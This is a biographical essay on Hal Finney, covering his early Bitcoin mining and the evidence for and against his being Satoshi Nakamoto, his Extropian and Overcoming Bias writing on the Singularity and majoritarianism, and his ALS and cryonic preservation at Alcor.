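Satoshi released version 0.1 on Thursday, January 8, and Finney told him he would look at it over the weekend. On Saturday morning Finney's copy connected, downloaded the first 49 blocks and crashed. He reported the crash at 11:13 a.m. and attached the program's log. Satoshi answered 39 minutes later. By mid-afternoon Finney had kept the program running for a while, and at 5:00 p.m. he completed, or "mined", block 78, which he remembered in 2013 as "block 70-something". Satoshi sent him a corrected version that evening, and at 7:33 p.m. (already January 11 in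 UTC) Finney posted "Running bitcoin" on Twitter.

The corrected version crashed too, and so did the next. At 7:30 p.m. on Sunday, January 11, block 170 recorded the first Bitcoin payment from one person to another, ten coins from Satoshi to Finney. The payment is usually dated January 12, which is the date in UTC. Two hours later Satoshi sent him version 0.1.3, which ran properly.

The two exchanged about fifteen emails over those days, mostly bug reports from Finney and fixes from Satoshi. On Monday Satoshi told Finney that he couldn't receive incoming connections from where he was, and that Finney's node had been "the main thing keeping the network going the first day or two".

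Finney thought he was the first person besides Satoshi to run Bitcoin, and he was probably right. Two nodes were already online when he first connected, one of them hidden behind Tor, but Waltz suspects both were Satoshi's. The software didn't mine unless it was connected to another node, so Satoshi would have needed two machines to start the network alone. Another early user, Dustin Trammell, believes he joined before Finney, but the earliest block he has proved he mined is number 309, from January 13.

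### A coin worth $10 million

On Saturday evening, between crashes, Finney congratulated Satoshi on the mailing list and raised the problem of what a bitcoin should be worth. Almost nobody would accept one at first, and he found it hard to argue for any particular price above zero. As "an amusing thought experiment", he imagined that Bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system, and assumed that all the coins together would then be worth as much as all the wealth in the world. He had found estimates of household wealth from $100 trillion to $300 trillion. With about 20 million coins, that gives

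$100 trillion / 20 million = $5 million

$300 trillion / 20 million = $15 million

or about $10 million a coin in the middle of the range.

Making a coin at the time cost a few cents of computing. Finney put the payoff at about 100 million to 1, which implies a cost of ten cents a coin. The bet was therefore worth taking if the chance of complete success was better than one in 100 million, and he asked whether the odds against Bitcoin were really that long.

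The assumption about wealth is the weak step. People who pay for everything in dollars still keep most of their wealth in houses, land and shares, so a currency can dominate payments and be worth far less than everything its users own. But the bet doesn't depend much on this assumption. If success made a coin worth only $100,000, a coin bought for ten cents would still pay a million to one.

### Leaving and coming back

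Finney soon stopped mining bitcoin because it made his computer run hot and the fan noise bothered him. By then he had about a thousand coins, according to *Nakamoto's Neighbor*.

He heard no more about Bitcoin until late 2010, when he was surprised to learn that it was still running and the coins had a price. He found his old wallet intact and moved the coins to one kept offline. He later sold most of them at around $100 each as his medical bills grew. He also went back to the code and found a way to speed up the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind Bitcoin's signatures that could make transactions up to 20% faster.

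Finney's last project was bcflick, a program to protect Bitcoin wallets. A wallet holds secret keys, and anyone who copies them can spend the coins. Mike Hearn, a Google engineer and early Bitcoin developer, suggested that Finney guard them with the "Trusted Computing" features of modern processors. These work with a chip called a TPM. Hearn told other developers in 2013 that the chip stores keys where a thief would struggle to extract them even if he had the machine. Finney had used secure hardware in RPOW to keep a server's keys from its own operator, and he wanted bcflick to give an ordinary user's keys similar protection. By then ALS had paralyzed him, and he wrote code with an eye tracker at what he guessed was a fiftieth of his old speed. He said in 2013 that bcflick was almost ready to release, but the Human Rights Foundation says he never quite finished it.

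### The case for Finney

Finney was an obvious suspect because he had the skill, had already built a token system on proof of work, and was closer to Bitcoin at its launch than any other named person. Kaplikov also pointed out that Finney's mail server had stamped two of Satoshi's emails with earlier times than Satoshi's own server had. This could happen if Finney had connected Satoshi's account to his own, but a wrongly set clock could also explain it, and Kaplikov acknowledged that he had no hard evidence.

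On March 6, 2014, Newsweek named Dorian Nakamoto, a former engineer whose birth name was Satoshi, as Bitcoin's inventor and found him in Temple City, a small town near Los Angeles. Finney had moved there in 1982 and lived for nine years less than two miles from the Nakamoto family home. Some people guessed that Finney had borrowed a neighbor's name. Andy Greenberg suspected instead that Finney had ghostwritten the paper that introduced Bitcoin.

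Greenberg sent 20,000 characters of Finney's writing to Juola & Associates, a firm that compares writing styles. Its chief scientist, John Noecker, said no other candidate the firm had tested was a better match for Nakamoto's writing, and told Greenberg he "may have found the real Satoshi Nakamoto".

New evidence discredited the theory within days. Dorian Nakamoto had lived elsewhere during Finney's years in Temple City. He denied any part in Bitcoin and said he had never heard of Finney. Finney's son Jason showed Greenberg the emails with Satoshi and the wallet record of the ten coins. Juola then found that Satoshi's emails matched the Bitcoin paper more closely than Finney's writing did. This doesn't rule out Finney, because the emails would also match the paper if he had written both as Satoshi. Greenberg found it more persuasive that nobody would have had a reason to fake such a conversation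 in January 2009, when the coins were worthless.

Finney told Greenberg, "I deny categorically these allegations." He wrote that he programmed in C and didn't understand the tricks Satoshi used in C++, a related but more intricate language. He also pointed out that anyone could read how he had struggled to understand the announcement. The 2008 messages support his account. Finney publicly proposed an unnecessary complication to the design and Satoshi corrected him, an exchange Finney would have had to stage if he was Satoshi.

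He gave his colleague Jon Callas a different reason, which Francis Tapon (2026), in *Debunking the "Finding Satoshi" Documentary*, reports from the film. Finney asked why he would deny inventing Bitcoin when he had a fatal disease and would be gone in two or three years. Callas took this as a yes. The illness alone doesn't prove that Finney was telling the truth, because he had a family to protect from thieves, but it's hard to see how he could have denied it more clearly.

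### The race

On Saturday, April 18, 2009, Finney ran a 10-mile race in Santa Barbara that started at 8:00 a.m. He finished in 78 minutes. An event photographer's picture shows him wearing the race number listed for him in the results.

Lopp compared the race with a set of emails that Hearn (2017) released in *Mike Hearn/Satoshi Nakamoto Email 1*. Hearn, who was working in Zurich, had sent Satoshi 32.51 coins as a test. Satoshi replied at 6:16 p.m. Zurich time, or 9:16 a.m. in California, that he had returned them and added 50 more. Finney was still two minutes from the finish. The return of the 32.51 coins is recorded in a block stamped 8:55 a.m., also during the race. The email is better evidence than the block, because the computer that mines a block sets its timestamp, and Lopp thinks Satoshi probably mined this one.

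Finney had time to schedule both the coin transfer and the email in advance, but little reason to. Hearn's message reached Satoshi at 6:08 a.m. in California, almost two hours before the race started. In that time Finney would have had to read it, write a reply explaining why Bitcoin's signature method can't encrypt comments, and set one program to send the coins and another to send the email afterward. But nobody was trying to identify Satoshi in April 2009, and if Finney had wanted to hide, he could have replied that afternoon. A private email would also have been no use as an alibi unless it was published. Hearn shared the first of the emails in 2012, and the full set came out three years after Finney's death.

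Lopp's other evidence that Finney was not Satoshi is weaker. Finney attended a conference in San Francisco on August 14 and 15, 2010. By then ALS had slowed his typing from 120 words a minute to pecking with a finger. Satoshi made 17 forum posts and four code changes on those two days. That would have been a lot of typing for Finney, although he could have gone online from the conference.

Finney's code also looks different from Satoshi's. In RPOW, Finney indented with tabs, put comments in blocks and joined the words of function names with underscores. Satoshi indented with spaces, used single-line comments and put capital letters inside names. A programmer can change these habits on purpose, so they are weaker evidence than the race.

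### One of two inventors?

*Finding Satoshi*, a documentary released on April 22, 2026, offers another way to reconcile the race with Finney's involvement. Its investigators, the business writer William Cohan and the private detective Tyler Maroney, argue that Finney shared the pseudonym with Len Sassaman, a younger cryptographer who had worked with him at PGP Corporation and who died in July 2011. They say Finney wrote the code, while Sassaman wrote the paper and handled the correspondence. Under this theory, Sassaman could have emailed Hearn while Finney was running. The directors don't claim to have proved it, according to ForkLog's *Documentary names Hal Finney and Len Sassaman as Bitcoin's creators* (2026).

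The main new evidence comes from Alyssa Blackburn, a data scientist at Baylor College of Medicine who studied when Satoshi was mining and writing. She found that Satoshi was mostly active between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Pacific time, and only Finney and Sassaman fitted this pattern among the film's six candidates, BSC News reported. That window is about as long as anyone's waking day, so it supports the idea that Satoshi lived on the West Coast but hardly singles out Finney. It also seems to fit Sassaman badly. Adam Back pointed out that Sassaman was based at a university in Belgium from 2004 to 2011, according to the Bitcoin Institute's *Finney + Sassaman 'Satoshi co-creators' theory*. The same hours run from 3 p.m. to 7 a.m. there.

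Blackburn's work appears on both sides of the argument, because Lopp credits her and her colleague Erez Aiden with discovering that Satoshi's transaction overlapped with the race. The two findings are compatible. The race rules out Finney working alone, while her data on hours concerns who else could have been involved. Pedro Solimano reports in *Did we finally find out who Satoshi Nakamoto is?* that she concluded it was "inconceivable" for Back, Nick Szabo or Wei Dai to be Satoshi, which is a narrower claim than the film's.

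Will Price, Finney's former boss at PGP Corporation, noticed that Finney contributed no code at work between the Bitcoin paper and the launch. "I think it was Bitcoin," he says in the film. He may well be right, but Satoshi said he had already been coding for a year and a half by then, and Finney was reviewing that code during those months. The gap would be expected whether Finney was helping Satoshi or had invented Bitcoin himself.

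Fran Finney, his widow, at first declined an interview but agreed after seeing the film. "I didn't think he wrote the whitepaper," she says, in Solimano's account. "But he could have helped." She adds that the film's version makes sense to her. Tapon notes that the film's closing text describes her as certain that her husband was not Satoshi and would not have kept a second identity. She seems to accept that he helped, perhaps more than he acknowledged, but she doesn't seem to believe he was half of Satoshi.

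Sassaman's part in the theory is harder to defend than Finney's. He publicly called Bitcoin "bunk" and "overhyped". The film presents these remarks as cover, but his widow, Meredith Patterson, told the author Benjamin Wallace that he meant them. She also said in the film, however, that he would have helped Finney without telling her. Callas and Bram Cohen, Sassaman's former roommate, told Wallace they doubted that Sassaman had the technical ability to create Bitcoin.

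Satoshi's early coins, about 1.1 million, have never moved. The filmmakers attribute this to the deaths of Finney and Sassaman, but Finney lived until 2014 and was selling his own few coins to pay for his care. Back was not convinced that either man would have left his family none of Satoshi's coins. Sassaman might have held the only keys, though nobody has found evidence of that.

Given the race, the claim can be true only if Finney belonged to a group in which somebody else sent the email and the coins that morning. Lopp accepts that this is possible but found no evidence of a group, and notes that Satoshi's code, emails and forum posts all follow the same sleep schedule. No message between Finney and Sassaman about inventing Bitcoin has surfaced. When Greenberg asked Finney whether he considered himself one of Bitcoin's creators in the more modest sense that any contributor to an open-source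 project is one, he raised his eyebrows for yes.

Index.vn reported that the New York Times named Back as the most likely Satoshi in the same month as the film, and that Back denied it. Nobody has proved that any candidate was Satoshi. The speculation harmed the Finneys, who faced extortion attempts and a hoax call that sent police to their home. In April 2024 the Human Rights Foundation announced the Finney Freedom Prize for people who advance Bitcoin and open-source software as tools for freedom.

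## Extropians, Overcoming Bias and cryonics, early 1990s to 2014

Finney wrote for more than fifteen years about how technology might change human beings. His first readers on the subject were the Extropians, a largely libertarian group that formed in California in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy* and later a mailing list. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death, and they expected more from markets and inventions than from governments. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

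Many Extropians were also cypherpunks. Tim May invited Finney from one list to the other, and *Extropy* published Finney's 1993 article on electronic cash. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, prominent Extropians included Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who both designed early forms of digital money, as well as the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became known for warning about artificial intelligence.

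Finney also wrote a review for *Extropy* of Vernor Vinge's *Fast Times at Fairmont High*, a science-fiction story about schoolchildren in a near future of wearable computers. But he did most of his writing on the mailing list. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* describes him as a frequent participant in the list's discussions of life extension, space colonization, nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

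### Uploads, AI and the Singularity

Vinge had popularized the idea of the Singularity, a point when greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that people before it can't foresee what follows. Finney first came across the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he reminded the list that the Singularity in that book seems to come from technology linking people's minds until they begin to merge into one, rather than from AI.

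In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, proposed a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Finney replied in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that the broad outline was plausible but that nobody could put dates on it. He called both AI and uploading "very uncertain in the time frame of three decades", because AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s and uploading needed breakthroughs in many fields at once. By November 2026, three decades later, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of AI research, but nobody had uploaded a human mind. Finney had given no odds, but his caution proved more justified for uploading than for AI.

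He also thought ethical concerns could slow research on either technology, because the work might expose conscious minds to painful or horrifying experiences. He added that existing AI was so primitive that the worry seemed almost laughable, but that it could become relevant if the field ever made real progress.

Finney also doubted that a Singularity would feel the way its enthusiasts expected. If everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but no faster for the people living through it. He also argued that if the Singularity meant a point beyond which earlier people couldn't understand life, it was already under way, since someone from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible.

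Hanson organized a longer discussion of Vinge's ideas on the list in September 1998. A common argument was that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects, so predicting their behavior was hopeless. Finney (1998) replied that insects have no understanding, and that the fair comparison is between their built-in model of the world and what people actually do. By that standard, insects do quite well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who might catch them, and lice and roaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. But a roach's model doesn't include pesticide, so the comparison supports predictions only about posthuman behavior that resembles something people have already encountered.

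Hanson pointed out that processors had become enormously faster over the century without much increase in economic growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to matter. He expected their total power to overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as people's, and their power grew to thousands, millions and then billions of times humanity's, problem-solving might increase by a similar factor.

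Hanson replied that even on those assumptions, computing power would double only about every two years at its current growth rate. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years and a billionfold one takes sixty, which is fast by historical standards but far from the sudden change Vinge described. Finney's argument leads to a sudden change only if the computers also speed up their own improvement, which he hadn't argued for in that exchange.

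### Deferring to the majority

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 to discuss errors in human judgment, and Finney wrote 33 posts for it over the next two years. The best known is *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, in which he argued that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than his own judgment. He described himself as giving in to his own biases, like a father in the comic strip *Peanuts* who changed his family's names to numbers as a way of giving in to a society run by numbers, rather than protesting against it.

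Finney drew a bell curve of opinions on some question and marked the truth a little to one side of the peak. Only people whose opinions are closer to the truth than the peak would do better by keeping them. If the average guess is 100 and the truth is 110, those are the people who guessed between 100 and 120. They make up about 34% of people if guesses have a standard deviation of 20, but only about 19% if the standard deviation is 40. Deferring to the average opinion therefore works best when people hold a wide range of views and their errors largely cancel out.

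Finney wrote that this group is always less than half of everyone, but that depends on the curve being symmetrical. If nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 200, the average is 110, and nine out of ten would do worse by adopting it. His broader conclusion, that people on average improve their estimates by deferring, holds for any curve if squared error is the measure:

average of the individuals' squared errors = squared error of the average + variance of the guesses

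In the example of the ten guesses, the individuals' squared errors average 1,000, while the squared error of the average guess is 100. Deferring to the average makes nine people slightly less accurate and the tenth much more accurate.

Finney proposed majority opinion as a default, which people should abandon only for strong reasons. Finding one's own view convincing wasn't enough, since overconfidence makes everyone's views seem convincing to them. He gave two answers to the objection that majoritarianism refutes itself because most people reject it. The first was that people do follow the crowd on most practical matters, whatever they believe about thinking for themselves. The second was that overconfidence was unlikely to have led him to a doctrine that told him to distrust his own judgment, so he could reasonably accept it even though the majority didn't.

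In *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, Hanson thanked Finney for stating the view clearly, then asked fifteen questions about how to apply it, such as whether the average should count babies or people who don't understand the question, and what to do if it differs from the view of the relevant experts. It is also unclear which kind of average to use. If one person puts the chance of an event at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but a geometric average, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to one, is about 9%. Hanson also doubted that most people disagreed with Finney. They might think themselves better than average judges and still agree that an average person, Finney included, should defer.

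Another participant on the blog tested Finney's doctrine with the example of his eye color. Most people have never seen his eyes and would guess brown, the most common color. If his eyes are blue, he shouldn't change his mind just because most people would guess otherwise. The doctrine allows for this case, since looking in a mirror gives him a strong reason to disagree. It is less helpful when two people have seen the same evidence and each thinks the other has misread it.

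Another problem is that an average of opinions is informative only if people form them separately, and people who all report the majority view are copying one another. In *Naming beliefs* (2008), Finney discussed Rolf Nelson's observation that English has no good term for what a person would have believed before deferring to everyone else. Finney thought this belief was arguably more useful to know, for both majoritarians and their critics.

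In another post, summarized in the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* listing, Finney described the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that flexible, tentative "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs" committed to one big idea. Yudkowsky later argued against this kind of modesty. He accepted that it can correct for bias, but said that many people overapplied it and had come to identify good reasoning with the humble fox. He named Finney's majoritarianism as an explicit form of it.

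### "Dying Outside"

In the summer of 2009, Finney learned that he had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. That October he published *Dying Outside* on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started after writing for Overcoming Bias. ALS patients usually die within two to five years, when they can no longer breathe. But a ventilator can keep them alive much longer, so Finney called the disease "only mostly fatal".

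Finney was surprised to read that more than 90% of patients refuse the ventilator and die. He accepted that there were practical reasons, above all the burden on caregivers, but thought that much of the objection came from people wrongly assuming that life without movement would be miserable. Most patients on ventilators describe their quality of life as acceptable or good. He noted a possible selection effect, which is a real weakness in the argument. Those who choose a ventilator are probably the people who expect to enjoy life on one, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence about how the other 90% would feel.

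Finney hoped to read, exchange messages and perhaps write code. He dreamed of contributing to open-source software "even from within an immobile body", which he thought would make life very much worth living. He was already recording his speech so that a synthesizer could imitate it. In the comments he wrote that his voice and right hand had weakened, which worried him because his whole plan depended on being able to communicate.

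In August 2010, Finney attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a yearly meeting about AI and related technologies, according to the Bitcoin Institute's *Was Hal Finney Satoshi?* He had an operation in mid-2011 to connect a breathing tube. By 2013, he had written bcflick using his eye tracker and built a device that let him adjust his wheelchair with the tracker too. "Even with the ALS, my life is very satisfying," he wrote that year.

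His forecast about his own life was therefore largely right. He also assumed in the essay that ALS would leave his thinking intact, but his wife, Fran, told Nicole Weinstock for Alcor's *CRYONICS 2nd Quarter 2019* that he felt he was losing his quick thinking and mental arithmetic.

### Cryonics

Finney also placed hope in cryonics, the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in case future medicine can revive him. By his first year at Caltech he had read Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book that launched the idea. Fran at first thought cryonics resembled the dream of going to heaven. He persuaded her to consider what medicine might achieve in the decades before they died, and they joined the Alcor Life Extension Foundation on October 15, 1992.

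Finney was a lifelong optimist about change and, as Fran recalled, wanted to see what the world would turn into. But he never claimed that revival was likely. "I've always considered cryonics a long shot," he wrote in the comments on his essay, adding that after the diagnosis it was "extremely reassuring" to have one more possible way out. This makes his membership easier to reconcile with majoritarianism, since he could accept most people's low estimate of the odds and still find the bet worthwhile, much as he had reasoned about bitcoin at ten cents.

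Alcor offers to preserve either the whole body or only the head. Finney chose the whole body because he believed that the muscles and spinal cord hold learned information that a cloned body would lack, as he explained in *Re: Vitrification* (2000). Alcor had just written to its members about vitrification, which replaces much of the body's water with chemicals that harden like glass instead of forming ice. The process then worked only for heads, and Alcor advised whole-body members to consider switching. Finney decided to wait. In 2009 he saw the irony that ALS would destroy much of the information he had hoped to save, and wondered whether to switch after all.

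Finney had decided to end life support once he could no longer communicate. On August 26, 2014, an air ambulance brought him to Arizona, where Alcor is based. Doctors sedated him and disconnected the ventilator. They expected him to stop breathing within an hour, but he lived for another 38 hours and died on the morning of August 28. Alcor's team restarted his circulation artificially, cooled him and replaced his blood with protective chemicals, then lowered his temperature to −196 °C over several days. He became Alcor's 128th patient and paid with life insurance and with bitcoins that admirers had donated, according to Alcor's *Case Summary*. The summary describes him as a whole-body patient, but Alcor's list of patients has him under "Neuro", meaning head only. The list may be wrong, since the summary is more detailed and dates from the time of the procedure.

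Most scientists doubt that anyone will ever revive such patients. Nobody has revived an adult mammal from that temperature or shown that the preserved brain keeps the structure that memory and personality depend on. Ice can form even when Alcor has time to prepare. The magazine issue that profiled Finney also reports on a man who died at a planned time in 2018, with a team standing by. A scan found extensive ice in his cerebellum and a little in his frontal lobes. Fran watched her husband's procedure and admired the care taken, but said, "I know that Hal's body in storage is damaged." She believes that revival will depend on learning to repair cells.

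### Tributes and influence

Max More, a founder of the Extropians who was running Alcor by 2014, announced the death to his old mailing list. In *Hal Finney cryopreserved* he called Finney an "honored cypherpunk and Bitcoin pioneer" and said he looked forward to throwing a party for Finney's revival. Phil Zimmermann called Finney a "rare genius" who hadn't had to sacrifice emotional intelligence for his intellectual gifts. Hanson remembered him as one of the sharpest contributors to the Extropians' list and a thoughtful critic of his papers.

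Most of these friends and colleagues were writing when Finney was dying or had just died. Mike Linksvayer had met him only briefly but had read him for nearly two decades. According to *Note to the future about notes to the future* (2024), Linksvayer wrote in 2009 that he trusted and respected hardly anyone's thoughts as much as Finney's.

There is less evidence that Finney changed what others thought or did. *Dying Outside* was the highest-voted post on LessWrong for many years, according to *Dying Outside Part 1*, Secular Solstice's adaptation for reading aloud at a ceremony. One commenter in France, who had been putting off signing up for cryonics, wrote that Finney's example was making him reconsider. Majoritarianism was a clear position for Hanson and Yudkowsky to argue with, though neither adopted it.

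The largest practical result came in 2018, after Finney's death, when Brad Armstrong, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and Alcor member, gave $5 million to set up the Hal Finney Cryonics Research Fund. The fund pays for work on preserving brains and on treating patients immediately after death. Armstrong admired Finney as a pioneer of cryptocurrency, so Finney's work on Bitcoin was at least as important a reason for the gift as his writing about the future.
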